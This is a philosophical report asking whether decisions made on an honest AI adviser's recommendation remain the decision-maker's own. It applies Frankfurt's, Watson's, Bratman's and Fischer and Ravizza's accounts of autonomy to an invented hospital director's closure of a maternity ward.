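# Whose decision is it after AI advice? Endorsement, reasons-responsiveness and historical accounts of autonomy

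## What it means for an advised decision to be one's own

Philosophers use "personal autonomy" to mean governing oneself, or acting on beliefs, values and motives that are in the relevant sense one's own. They have disagreed for half a century about what makes these one's own, most often using brainwashing and addiction as test cases. Advice from AI systems raises the question in a milder form. A person may consult such a system before most of her important decisions and usually do as it recommends, while still making each final choice herself.

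This report uses one invented case throughout. Mara directs a network of hospitals. For three years she has consulted one AI adviser on every serious decision, including which surgeons to hire, which buildings to sell and when to give way to the union. The adviser is truthful, gives its reasons, has no hidden aims and doesn't exploit her weaknesses. It carries out her orders even when it has advised against them, though she goes against its advice less and less often. This spring it recommended closing the maternity ward of a rural hospital, because the ward handles too few births to keep its staff in practice and the money would save more lives elsewhere. Mara read the reasons, found them convincing and ordered the ward closed. Local women will now have to drive an hour to give birth. Was the decision Mara's?

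Mara is the principal, the person the AI system serves and whose instructions it carries out. She relies on heavy counsel, meaning that she seeks advice on most of her important decisions over a long time and usually follows it. Her case is simplified but plausible, because *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, describes users who ask "what should I do" and treat the answer as authoritative.

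The AI's obedience to Mara's orders doesn't settle whether her decisions are her own, because obedience starts only once there is an order. If the order came from the AI's advice in some sense that matters, then an AI that faithfully carries it out is putting its own recommendation into effect in Mara's name. Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), compare a person's authority over her own motives to that of a political leader, who can hold office without having the power to govern. A person can likewise have authority over her motives without having power over them. Buss and Westlund also point out that anyone who acts has to treat her own judgment as final, even if she has judged only that she should do what somebody else advises. So the fact that Mara made up her mind shows very little, since the same is true of people who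 govern themselves badly or hardly at all.

### Autonomy and its neighbours

In *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2025), John Christman identifies two kinds of condition in most theories of autonomy, competence and authenticity. Competence covers the abilities needed for self-government, such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity requires that the desires and values a person acts on be in some sense her own. Someone can meet either condition without the other. A brilliant planner may be pursuing ends that a cult gave her, and a man who knows exactly what he cares about may be too disorganised to act on it. Mara can follow an argument, change her mind and see a decision through, so the doubt is whether the priorities she acted on were her own, above all her readiness to trade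 the valley's access to a ward for lives saved elsewhere.

A person can have autonomy over a single decision or over her life as a whole. Christman mentions the addicted smoker, who generally runs her life well enough but cannot control this one habit. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, contrast two more cases. Ali does more or less as she pleases, except that her employer keeps giving her projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for others. She lacks local autonomy at work but has global autonomy over her life. Bari lives in an isolated community that expects her to look after relatives, cook and obey her husband, though it leaves her a good deal of latitude in how she does so. She has local autonomy but lacks global autonomy. Relying heavily on advice could put Mara in either position. She may have freely chosen to run her working life this way,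 with only the occasional decision not her own. Or each order she gives might prove to be her own when examined, but she may have lost control over the overall direction of her work because one source now shapes which problems she sees as serious and how she ranks them.

Christman separates basic autonomy, the minimal status of someone responsible, independent and able to speak for herself, from an ideal that very few people may ever reach. He argues that basic autonomy has to include most adults because, on some views, legal responsibility and equal political standing depend on it, as does protection from paternalism, or interference with someone for her own good. Denying that Mara has basic autonomy would therefore be drastic. It would invite others to manage her affairs as they would a child's, and hardly anyone wants to say that of a working hospital director. A more believable complaint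 is that she has basic autonomy but has drifted a long way from the ideal. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's list of meanings, which Rubel and colleagues adopt, helps to clarify this complaint. "Autonomy" can mean the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, a personal ideal, or a right that others must respect. The dispute is over whether Mara actually governs herself, since nobody need doubt that she has the capacity and the right to do so.

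Freedom concerns whether a person can act as she wants, without constraint and, on some accounts, with the resources to succeed, whereas autonomy concerns the wants themselves. Nothing stopped Mara from keeping the ward open, so her freedom is not in question.

Moral responsibility is harder to separate from autonomy. Buss and Westlund observe that someone who cannot tell right from wrong may still govern herself, and so may do wrong autonomously without being to blame. But they also tie the most minimal kind of self-government to being accountable for what one does, so the two ideas are connected. In Mara's case, they at least require different evidence. The families in the valley can hold her accountable because she held the office, had the reasons in front of her and signed, but those facts don't show whether the values that made the reasons persuasive were her own.

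### Where Mara's case falls among the risks from AI

Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, uses a related division, between authenticity and agency, to sort the ways AI might damage autonomy. Authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs, values, motivations and reasons are her own rather than the product of manipulative or distorting influences. The risks to it include manipulation, deception, and the habit of adapting one's preferences to whatever a recommendation system shows. Agency concerns whether a person can act on her beliefs and values and has meaningful options in matters of practical importance. Biased algorithms that keep patients from health care, large-scale surveillance, and systems that override people for their own good all damage agency.

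Prunkl sets out to explain why policy documents that all promise to protect human autonomy recommend such different things. The European Commission's expert group wants no unjustified coercion, deception or manipulation, which is a demand about authenticity. Other documents recommend that people keep their decision-making power, which concerns agency. Mara's arrangement appears to satisfy both demands. The adviser neither deceives nor manipulates her, where manipulation is roughly influence that works by trickery, by exploiting weaknesses or by bypassing a person's reasoning. Her office has also kept the power to decide throughout.

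One item on Prunkl's agency list, the loss of competence to make decisions, might still apply to Mara. Prunkl says it could follow when people routinely outsource their decisions to AI systems. Whether it belongs on that list is debatable, since a person needs competence to form a judgment as much as to carry one out. *Autonomy by design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses AI support for skilled decisions, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a judge's parole ruling, and places competence and authenticity side by side as the two things at stake. For the base case, suppose that Mara's competence is intact. If the adviser vanished tomorrow, she could run the network without it, only more slowly.

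That leaves authenticity. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, approaches it through "sourcehood", the extent to which a user is the ultimate source of their own actions. It assumes that relying on a language model for a consequential decision, such as whether to quit a job, could reduce sourcehood. But it considers a single brief exchange, while Mara has had three years of explained advice, which allowed far more time for her to weigh what she hears and for it to change her. Prunkl asks whether using a system leads to an "unwarranted distortion" of someone's beliefs, motivations or decisions, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as unwarranted. Three years of good arguments have surely changed what Mara believes and cares about, but medical school would have done that too.

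### Three families of answer

Philosophers have offered many tests for when a choice is a person's own, and three families of them matter here.

On an endorsement account, a choice is someone's own if it fits attitudes that represent her standpoint, such as her values, her policies or her higher-order desires (desires about which of her desires should move her). On this view, the closure is Mara's if she stands behind both it and the motives that led her to it.

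On a reasons-responsiveness account, a choice is someone's own if the process that produced it would register and act on a suitable range of reasons. One test of Mara's decision to close the ward is whether she would have kept it open if she had learned that snow shuts the road to the next hospital for weeks every winter.

On a historical account, a choice is someone's own only if she acquired the attitudes behind it in an acceptable way. The three years before the order therefore matter as much as the order itself, because Mara may have learned during them to rank the network's totals above the valley's access.

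The borders between these families are a matter of convenience. Buss and Westlund put Christman and Alfred Mele, who both attend closely to a person's past, in a group defined by responsiveness to one's own reasoning, while Christman describes the same body of work as a focus on personal history. Individual theories also combine elements of different families. Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) requires that a person identify with the influences that motivate her, which is an endorsement condition, and that this identification meet certain procedural constraints.

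A surer way to tell the theories apart is by what each counts as relevant beyond the person's present state of mind. Buss and Westlund identify two candidates, how she came to have her attitudes and how those attitudes relate to reality. A strict endorsement theorist counts neither, so they call such a view "doubly internalist". On this view, if Mara's order is in harmony with her values, neither the origin of those values nor the accuracy of the birth figures affects whose decision it was. A reasons-responsiveness theorist requires that the decision process be able to pick up the facts. One wrong figure, given in good faith, need not disqualify the decision, but a process that could never have caught the error might. A historical theorist cares about the past but need not require accuracy. On the views of Christman and Mele, as Buss and Westlund present them, a person can govern herself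 while holding all kinds of false beliefs about what she has reason to do.

All three families assume that a choice can be a person's own even if earlier events causally determined it. Incompatibilists reject this, holding that when events beyond our control determine our motives, the power of those motives does not reflect our authority. They see mind control as only a striking example of what is true of every determined choice. This is a serious position, but it gives little help with Mara's case. On this view, if causes outside her control determined the decisions Mara made before she met the adviser, those decisions were no more hers than the closure is, and the adviser has taken nothing from her. To ask whether heavy counsel makes a difference, one has to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that some determined choices are one's own and some are not.

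### The benchmark of ordinary advice

Any account of autonomy has to allow for ordinary reliance on experts. A patient has the operation her surgeon recommends, a tenant signs the settlement her lawyer drafted, and a head of government adopts the plan her ministers bring her. None of them could check more than a fraction of what they are told. If basic autonomy has to include most adults, and most adults rely on experts in this way, then an account that makes all such reliance non-autonomous is mistaken, even if it handles brainwashing well.

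This counts against any theory that equates self-government with independence from other people. Some philosophers do require what Christman calls substantive independence: a person must be free of external constraint, especially from others, in forming her desires and plans. On this view, she lacks autonomy even if she freely chose the arrangement that constrains her. These philosophers think it perverse to call people autonomous when they willingly enter lives of subordination. But as Christman notes, the requirement then limits autonomy to lives that a particular outlook already approves of. A version strict enough to deny that Mara is autonomous merely because she consults so much would also have trouble counting the patient as autonomous.

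Philosophers have examined this question most closely in medicine, with mixed findings. Onora O'Neill, in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), describes an optimistic picture in which trust and patient autonomy go together: the patient, as the doctor's equal, hears a full explanation and decides whether to consent. She says this requires huge changes in the terms and conditions of medical practice. *Deferring to expertise whilst maintaining autonomy* argues that dependence on experts is not troubling in itself, but that patients find it difficult in practice to do anything except defer, whether or not they know how limited medical expertise can be, and that this threatens their autonomy. The benchmark therefore rules out rejecting all reliance on advice, but does not show that every instance of reliance is compatible with autonomy.

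The fact that Mara's adviser is a machine doesn't obviously matter either. *AI as IA* (2025), an essay on using AI to augment human thinking, concludes that the same considerations of autonomy apply to human and artificial advisers. Its example is Theodore, who wants a decent pension but doesn't want to learn about investing, so he leaves most of his investment decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial. Nobody should criticise him for that. But according to the essay, a person who systematically defers on weighty ethical choices, and can only repeat the device's rationale when asked to justify one, has arguably failed to develop an important part of herself.

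Mara's case is somewhere between the two. She wants help with budgets and leases, as Theodore does, but closing the ward also meant weighing the safety of some women against the lives of other people, which no spreadsheet can settle. She also asks her adviser about a wider range of subjects than the patient or the tenant does. The surgeon's patient takes his word about her knee, but hears other views on everything else from her husband, her sister-in-law and a newspaper. Mara takes medical questions, leases and decisions about the valley to the same adviser. If she had to defend the closure at a public meeting in the valley, it is not obvious whether she would be giving her own reasons or repeating the adviser's, or what the difference would be if she believed every word.

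## Endorsement accounts: the decision is yours if you stand behind it

Endorsement theorists would see no problem with Mara defending the closure using arguments she first heard from the adviser. On their view, the arguments are hers if she stands behind them and behind her own readiness to act on them, whoever thought of them first. Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in 1971. Gary Watson and Michael Bratman accepted the general idea but disagreed with him about what it takes to stand behind a motive, and that disagreement matters once Mara has any doubts.

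### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. A person has many of these at once, and Frankfurt uses "will" only for the one that moves her to act, or would move her if she acted. Her will can differ from her intention, because she may firmly intend to work but be moved by a stronger desire when the time comes.

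People also have desires about their desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want to act on it. The doctor has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because a person with a second-order volition wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt thinks that having such volitions is essential to being a person. He calls a creature without them, such as an animal or a small child, a "wanton", meaning that it doesn't care which of its desires prevails. A wanton may still reason very well about how to get what it wants without ever considering whether to want it.

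Frankfurt then compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he sides with the desire to refrain, so when the craving wins he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he does not care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks this man's will is not free, since the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But he thinks the man still takes the drug freely and of his own free will, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

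Mara has a desire to do what the adviser recommended and another to spare the women of the valley a long drive. She wants the first to move her to act, and it does, so the order is hers. An unwilling Mara would have spent a year telling herself to stop asking the adviser, yet kept asking. A wanton Mara would follow the advice because that was easiest, never having considered whether she wanted to live that way. Frankfurt requires little beyond this, as his example of the willing addict shows. Even if Mara had become unable to go against the adviser, she would still have ordered the closure of her own free will, as long as she wanted its recommendations to move her. She would lack only the freedom to have a different will, which she does have in the base case.

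A figure in one of Frankfurt's footnotes resembles Mara more closely than any addict does. A admires B so much that he wants whatever desire moves B to move him too, even though he doesn't know what B wants to do. This is awkward for Frankfurt, who has just argued that nobody can want a desire to be her will unless she already has that desire. He sets the case aside as non-standard, but heavy reliance on advice often works this way. On Monday, Mara may want Thursday's recommendation to determine what she does, even though she doesn't yet know what it will be. A natural repair is to say that she already has a general desire to do whatever the adviser recommends.

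Frankfurt later required wholeheartedness as well, meaning roughly that the person must not be divided about which of her desires she wants to act on. He had already recognized in 1971 that second-order desires can conflict too, and that someone who cannot settle such a conflict may end up with no second-order volition at all, a bystander to whatever moves her. Mara might want the mortality figures to move her and also want to be the kind of director whom the valley's frightened residents can move. If she never settles this, it is unclear whether the order expresses her own will or just the stronger desire. She can be wholehearted without being enthusiastic, though, since she can be sad about the ward and still undivided, as a patient can be about a painful operation.

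### Watson on valuing and wanting

Watson (1975) argues in *Free Agency* that Frankfurt looked for the person's standpoint in the wrong place, because a desire about a desire is still only a desire. Watson locates that standpoint in what the person values, meaning what she judges good or worth doing. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She wants to do it but places no value on it, not even a small value outweighed by her love for the child. Wanting and valuing can have the same object, but the motive comes from a different source. One person wants to eat because she is hungry, and another because she judges that she needs the nourishment.

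Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", she would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Together with her beliefs about the facts, these values yield judgments about what to do, all things considered. This system of evaluation is her standpoint, and she acts freely when her actions come from it. He admits that crediting most people with a coherent plan of life is something of a fiction, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend.

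An attitude can sound like a value without being one. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may recoil from it, and feel guilty, while seeing no justification for staying married. Watson attributes that aversion to upbringing alone and does not count it among the person's values. The same test applies to Mara. Suppose that after three years the phrase "low-volume unit" alone makes her uneasy. If that unease led her to sign, and she could not explain when calm why closing such wards is justified despite the harm to places like the valley, then the closure didn't come from her values, even though she felt no conflict. In the base case she passes this test, because she found the reasons convincing and would defend giving up access to save lives.

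Watson and Frankfurt disagree about the case where Mara simply trusts the adviser and has no view of her own about the ward. Frankfurt counts the decision as hers if she wants the adviser's recommendation to move her, but Watson requires her to judge that closing the ward is the thing to do. She can reach that judgment through trust, by combining her factual belief that the adviser is usually right about staffing and survival rates with her own concern for patients. It is harder to see how this works when she defers to the adviser about how much the valley's access matters compared with lives elsewhere, because her own standpoint was supposed to supply that ranking.

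### A standing policy of deference

Bratman starts from the fact that people make plans and carry them out over years. Buss and Westlund say his account requires harmony between what a person does and her more or less long-term plans. The attitudes that matter most for Mara are what Bratman calls self-governing policies, which concern what a person will treat as a reason when she deliberates. For example, someone who still feels a wish for revenge might have a policy of not counting it in favour of doing anything. If such a policy doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies, it represents her own standpoint because it keeps her thinking coherent from one year to the next.

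Bratman's theory fits heavy counsel better than a theory about single choices does, because heavy counsel is a practice that goes on for years. Suppose that after the first year Mara compared the decisions in which she had followed the adviser with those in which she hadn't, and adopted a policy of treating its recommendation on serious matters as settling the question unless she found a mistake in it. The orders she gives under the policy are hers because the policy is hers. She need not endorse each decision separately, just as someone who has decided to save a tenth of her pay need not decide it again every month.

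But in the case as first described, Mara only went against the advice less and less often, and she may never have adopted a policy of deferring to it. A self-governing policy is a commitment, not just a trend in someone's behaviour, so if she merely drifted into deferring, Bratman's theory gives her less support than it seems to.

Now suppose that she did adopt the policy but, on the morning she has to sign, she doesn't want to. If she is dreading the public meeting, she adopted the policy to overrule feelings like this, and she governs herself by signing. If she suspects that the adviser has given the valley too little weight, the policy's exception applies, and she should look into it before she signs. The case is harder if she looks, finds no mistake, agrees with every step, and still cannot see the order as her own.

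On Watson's view, Mara's considered judgment represents where she stands, so she should sign, and her policy also supports signing. Frankfurt's later work suggests the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* credit him with the example of a mother who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption but cannot identify with doing it. They also explain his term "volitional necessity", the experience of being unable to will anything else, which he regards as the best indication of where a person stands. If Mara's reluctance is like the mother's, signing would go against what she cares about most, even though it fits both her judgment and her policy.

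She could also drop the policy. Buss and Westlund point out that a person can govern herself at a given moment while defying the constraints she earlier tried to put on herself, so a refusal could be just as much her own. But if she no longer stands behind the policy and signs an order out of habit, the policy cannot make that order hers.

Mara might also sigh, think that this is how she works now, and sign, which is probably the most common case in offices. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, would count this as enough. He holds that people make their motives their own by consenting to them, whether with approval or "in weary resignation", and that this usually happens so easily that nobody notices. The motive would be foreign to Mara only if she made a real effort to dissociate herself from it.

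### The case for endorsement

On an endorsement account, anyone who claims that the order wasn't Mara's has to find something in Mara that rejects it. It isn't enough that the critic would have kept the ward open or finds so much reliance on a machine undignified. This protection is valuable because so much depends on being recognised as someone who runs her own affairs. The account also explains why the unwilling addict is a victim of his craving, and it would give us reason to take seriously the users who later said "it wasn't me" about things they had done on an AI's advice.

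Endorsement accounts allow for dependence that a person chooses. A gambler who hands his wages to his sister every Friday depends on her, but by Frankfurt's standard he governs himself better for it, because the arrangement keeps a desire he rejects from becoming his will. An adviser might help Mara in the same way. If she knows that she tends to give in to whoever shouted at her last, and would rather be moved by the evidence, consulting the adviser brings her will closer to the one she wants.

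Frankfurt also doesn't require good reasoning. He allows that a person may be capricious and irresponsible in forming her second-order volitions, and he sets no limit on the grounds she may have for them. A man who leaves his savings to a donkey sanctuary because of a dream has a silly reason, but the decision is still his. If autonomy required thinking well, people who think badly would have no claim to make their own mistakes. The same reasoning applies to the surgeon's patient. She wants her surgeon's judgment to decide what to do about her knee, so the operation is her choice, however little anatomy she knows.

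### The "Claude Boys"

The willing addict is an easy case to accept because his dependence covers only one thing. Someone who cheerfully defers about everything is a harder test. Late in 2024 a post on X described the Claude Boys, high-school students who "live by the Claude and die by the Claude", carrying the AI system Claude with them and constantly asking it what to do. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, an essay that treats the episode as a warning, reports that the post was a joke but that hundreds of people online then performed the identity, adopting the slogan and setting up websites. The essay names one such site and no students. Putting a slogan on a website doesn't show that someone lets a chatbot decide whether they go to college, and the essay's closing worry that "ironic performance becomes earnest practice" suggests that much of the performance was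 still ironic. The Claude Boys are therefore more useful as a thought experiment than as evidence about teenagers.

Suppose a man called Kit asks Claude which courses to take, whom to date and whether to forgive his father, and does what it recommends. He sincerely likes living this way and would be upset if he had to stop. On Frankfurt's account, Kit resembles the willing addict, without the addiction, and his choices are his own, though many people will find that hard to believe.

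An endorsement theorist could question whether Kit is as described. He can recite a slogan without having a second-order volition, and if he has never cared what moves him, he is what Frankfurt calls a wanton. Watson's test is stricter than Frankfurt's, since Kit would have to be ready to defend his obedience, in a cool moment, as part of a good life. Watson also holds that a free agent must rank the alternatives before him by their worth, and Kit has handed nearly all of that ranking over to Claude. His one remaining principle is to do as Claude recommends. That is a very thin set of values, but if Kit holds it sincerely, Watson's paper doesn't seem to exclude it.

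Cosmos Institute argues that if an outside system continually judges for people what is best, they risk "becoming alienated from the practice of governing ourselves", even if they endorse the standpoint from which it judges. An endorsement theorist has to disagree, because on such a view alienation requires some rejection or estrangement, and Kit feels neither. The essay's more basic reason is that people develop partly by choosing, including by struggling and making mistakes. This may well be a good reason for Kit to put his phone away, but one can accept it and still hold that his choices are his own, much as one can think that a hermit is wasting his life by his own decision. That answer works, but it means that Kit's choices count as his own just as much as those of someone who thought about deference for a year and then chose it. On Frankfurt's theory, reading the adviser's reasons before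 she signs also doesn't make Mara's decision any more her own.

### What authorises the endorsement?

Watson argued that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. If so, it is unclear why a second-order volition should represent Mara's own position when the desire it concerns doesn't. Suppose Mara wants to follow the recommendation and wants that desire to win. She may have acquired this second preference without thinking about it, and not care whether she keeps it. She would then be a wanton with respect to her second-order desires. If a third-order desire is needed to make the second-order one hers, then a fourth-order desire is needed to make the third-order one hers, and so on without end.

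Frankfurt anticipated this objection in the same 1971 paper, replying that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to settle. Watson found this arbitrary if it only meant refusing to consider any higher-order desires. But if the commitment itself settles whether the desire is the person's own, then the levels of desire are irrelevant, because people usually commit themselves directly to courses of action. Mara wonders whether to close the ward long before she wonders which of her desires to encourage.

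Frankfurt tried again at least twice, as Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" he compared the person to someone checking a sum. She could always check again, but stopping isn't arbitrary if she has found no conflict and expects none. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992) he replaced the decision to stop with satisfaction, a state in which the person has no tendency to change her condition. Since satisfaction is the absence of an impulse and not another attitude, nothing further has to authorise it.

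The comparison with arithmetic answers the charge of arbitrariness. Mara doesn't have to examine her preferences at every level, just as an accountant doesn't have to keep adding up the same column. But a second check is useful only if the original error wouldn't affect it too. A faulty calculator will give the same wrong total twice. Mara is in much the same position if she settles her doubts about relying on the adviser by asking the adviser, even when its answers are honest. Frankfurt could reply that there is no error to make here, because on his view the decision "determines what the person really wants". But if so, arithmetic is a poor comparison, because deciding on a total doesn't make it correct.

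Satisfaction ends the regress more cleanly, but it is too easy to achieve. Peeters finds it too weak and at odds with Frankfurt's own view that a person is active in relation to her motives. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, goes further and traces the problem to Frankfurt's reliance on the attitudes a person takes towards her own desires. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a more sympathetic chapter, presents Frankfurt as trying to avoid passivity in how people care about what they care about. For Mara the problem is practical, because a director who has thought her reliance through and one who has been too busy to think about it may both feel no inclination to change.

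Other theories share Frankfurt's difficulty. Whittingham argues in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy* that every theory that privileges one part of the self, including Watson's, has trouble explaining where that part gets its authority over the rest. Watson's way of stopping the regress may be the best that endorsement accounts offer. A person can disown one of her values only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. She cannot disown all of them at once, because she would have no standpoint left from which to do so. The whole system therefore needs no further endorsement. Buss and Westlund would still object that reflective people can distance themselves from any particular judgment, even a rational one, as the mother in the adoption case seems to do.

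People can also be mistaken about themselves when they endorse a motive. Peeters reports that David Velleman compares identification, in Frankfurt's sense, to the case of Freud's "Rat Man", who acknowledged his love for his father and repressed his hatred. In Velleman's view, trying to disown part of himself made him ill. People who identify with some of their motives may be confusing themselves with an ideal they have of themselves. Mara might think of herself as a director who follows the evidence, and treat her pity for the valley as not really hers. Frankfurt would say she is taking a side, but she could equally be flattering herself, and her pity could be as much a part of her as anything else.

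### If the adviser produced the endorsement

Watson's answer to the regress gives authority to a person's values as a whole, but three years of advice may have changed many of Mara's values. The adviser may even have led her to like the arrangement. Suppose that in the second year she asked the adviser whether she was relying on it too much. It answered truthfully that things had gone better when she followed its advice, and that she could safely carry on. She believed it, and her unease faded.

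Frankfurt argues that a person becomes responsible for her character by taking responsibility for it, which she does when she identifies with some of her attitudes, whether or not she caused herself to have them. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to form them by their own voluntary acts. For Frankfurt, responsibility depends on a person's present effort to define and manage herself. Even someone who brought about her own bad habits can renounce them and struggle against them, and if they still move her, they do so against her will.

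Much of this is persuasive. Nobody chooses their first values, and it would be odd to say that Mara's concern about death rates isn't really hers because she acquired it in medical school. Frankfurt's view also gives her something she can do, since she can decide today whether to go on trusting the adviser, even though she cannot change how she came to trust it.

A second Mara, whose contentment a surgeon installed overnight by altering her brain, poses a problem for endorsement accounts. Her present attitudes match the first Mara's exactly, so a strict endorsement theorist has to give both the same verdict. Buss and Westlund report that such examples have led some philosophers to add conditions about a person's past. Dworkin's requirement of "procedural independence" is one such condition. Frankfurt accepted something close to the strict verdict as early as 1971. In another footnote, he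 supposes that someone deliberately addicted the willing addict, and says that both that person and the addict may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who flick two switches for the same light at the same instant, neither aware of the other.

The comparison doesn't quite fit the case. It concerns moral responsibility, and a person might be morally responsible for an act that she did not govern in any fuller sense. Also, the other man in Frankfurt's footnote causes only the addiction. As far as Frankfurt tells the story, the addict's delight in it is his own, so two people each flick a switch. When a surgeon installs the delight as well, it is as if the person at the first switch also moved the hand at the second.

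Mara's honest conversation with her adviser is nothing like surgery, and most people would probably agree with Frankfurt that the contentment it left her with is hers. He would add that standing behind a decision is what makes it one's own, so her contentment was never meant as evidence of anything further. This position is consistent, but it leaves him unable to say what is wrong in the surgeon's case that isn't also wrong in the adviser's. Anyone who thinks Mara and the woman in the surgeon's case differ in how far they govern themselves has to consider more than their endorsement, either whether it would survive bad news about the adviser or how each of them came by it.

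## Reasons-responsiveness accounts: the decision is yours if it answers to reasons

Suppose Mara would remain content with her adviser and keep consulting it even if its forecasts failed for a year and two wards closed by mistake. An endorsement theorist can still call her orders her own, but a reasons-responsiveness theorist has grounds to doubt it, because no bad news about the adviser would change what she does.

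A sailing example shows the appeal of this view. In *Replies*, the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza (2000) mention a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where he is going. If the rudder had instead jammed on exactly the course he wanted, he would be pleased with the heading and would choose it again. But he still wouldn't be steering, because the boat would stay on that course even if a reef appeared ahead. Similarly, someone who cannot register what counts against her choice doesn't control it, even if she fully endorses it and it happens to be right.

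Buss and Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest two other reasons for the view. One is that when we do something very badly, we don't really do it at all. This isn't convincing, since someone who plays the violin very badly is still playing it. The other, which is better, is that most people want to do what they can justify, as well as wanting particular things. If Mara signs because she wants to save lives, and the closure will in fact cause deaths, then in a sense she never authorised what she is doing.

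### Fischer and Ravizza's test

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out the best-known version in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They focus on "guidance control", which they distinguish from "regulative control", or genuine access to alternatives. Fischer (2006) explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that a person can guide what she does without having any alternative open to her, so we would still have guidance control if earlier events turned out to determine everything we do. A person has guidance control if the mechanism of her action, meaning the process that actually produced it, is her own and moderately reasons-responsive.

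To test a mechanism, we hold it fixed, imagine different circumstances and ask what it would have led the person to do. She need not have been able to bring those circumstances about. They matter because they reveal a disposition of the process that actually operated, much as we can tell that a glass on a shelf is fragile from the fact that it would shatter if it fell.

The test has two parts, receptivity and reactivity. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate it with someone who pays $50 for a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. If the ticket had cost $5 million, she would have recognised a sufficient reason not to buy it. But one such case isn't enough. If she would have recognised such a reason at $5 million but not at $6 million, and couldn't explain the difference, we would doubt that she was responsible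 for buying the ticket. So Fischer and Ravizza require the cases in which a person would recognise a reason to form an understandable pattern. The pattern must make sense to an outside observer and be at least minimally grounded in reality, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.

Reactivity is the ability to turn a recognised reason into a choice and then an action. Here Fischer and Ravizza require much less, only one possible case in which the person does otherwise for a good reason. They think one case is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any of them. Many critics have rejected this claim, and Todd and Tognazzini report that Fischer later argued the theory could do without it.

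Alfred Mele's example of Fred shows how little the reactivity condition requires. Fred's agoraphobia has kept him at home for ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding because of it. He would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so he meets the condition. Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible for staying in, although they wouldn't call him blameworthy, and reply that he differs from someone with an irresistible urge or someone whose brain another person is manipulating. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires far more control than this. Mara would be in Fred's position if she would defy her adviser only if a patient were going to die that night.

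The mechanism must also be the person's own. She makes it her own by "taking responsibility" for it, which Fischer describes as happening gradually through moral education. A child comes to believe that her choices affect the world and that she is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude. According to *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden, 2018), she takes this attitude towards processes of a certain kind, so she doesn't have to renew it with each decision.

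### From responsibility to autonomy

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about moral responsibility, though on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading they also suggest that anyone who fails the responsiveness condition doesn't really govern herself. We have to change some details to use the theory for autonomy. The requirement to recognise moral reasons seems out of place, since a swindler who doesn't recognise them may still run his own life skilfully. He needs to recognise whatever bears on his choices, including his own interests and the things he cares about.

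Fischer and Ravizza also allow a person to be responsible for an action because of something they did earlier. A man who drinks until he loses control and then crashes his car may be to blame for the crash, even though he wasn't governing what he did at the time. Mara could likewise be responsible for closing the ward simply because she chose to rely on the adviser, whether or not she governed the closure. Autonomy also comes in degrees, while Fischer and Ravizza want a line between people who are responsible and people who aren't. Fred may count as responsible by their standard, but few people would describe him as in charge of his life.

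Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, nevertheless links autonomy closely to responsibility. He argues that the more autonomously someone makes a choice, the more responsible she is for it, other things being equal. We give people credit for how they exercise their autonomy, and this kind of credit implies responsibility. If so, a theory of autonomy has to include the capacities that responsibility requires. He is criticising "formal" views, which define autonomy by the structure of a person's attitudes or the procedure that produced them, and don't require any ability to recognise genuine reasons. Such views also tend to treat facts and values differently, which he finds arbitrary. If not knowing the birth figures could make the decision less Mara's own, it is hard to see why being unable to appreciate what an hour's drive means to a woman in labour couldn't do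 the same.

On Knutzen's view, a bad choice can still be autonomous. He holds that Adam and Eve have to be able to appreciate the reasons that bear on eating the fruit, but that they can then eat it autonomously. He contrasts this with the view that they are autonomous only as long as they don't eat it.

Susan Wolf sets a more ambitious standard than Fischer and Ravizza. She requires that people be able to form, assess and revise their values through an appreciation of "the True and the Good". For Wolf, much depends on whether Mara could come to see that she had ranked lives and access wrongly. Bernard Berofsky focuses more on the obstacles, which he identifies as inner states that persist because neither experience nor new information can change them. He would count the unshakeable contentment described at the start of this section as one of these obstacles.

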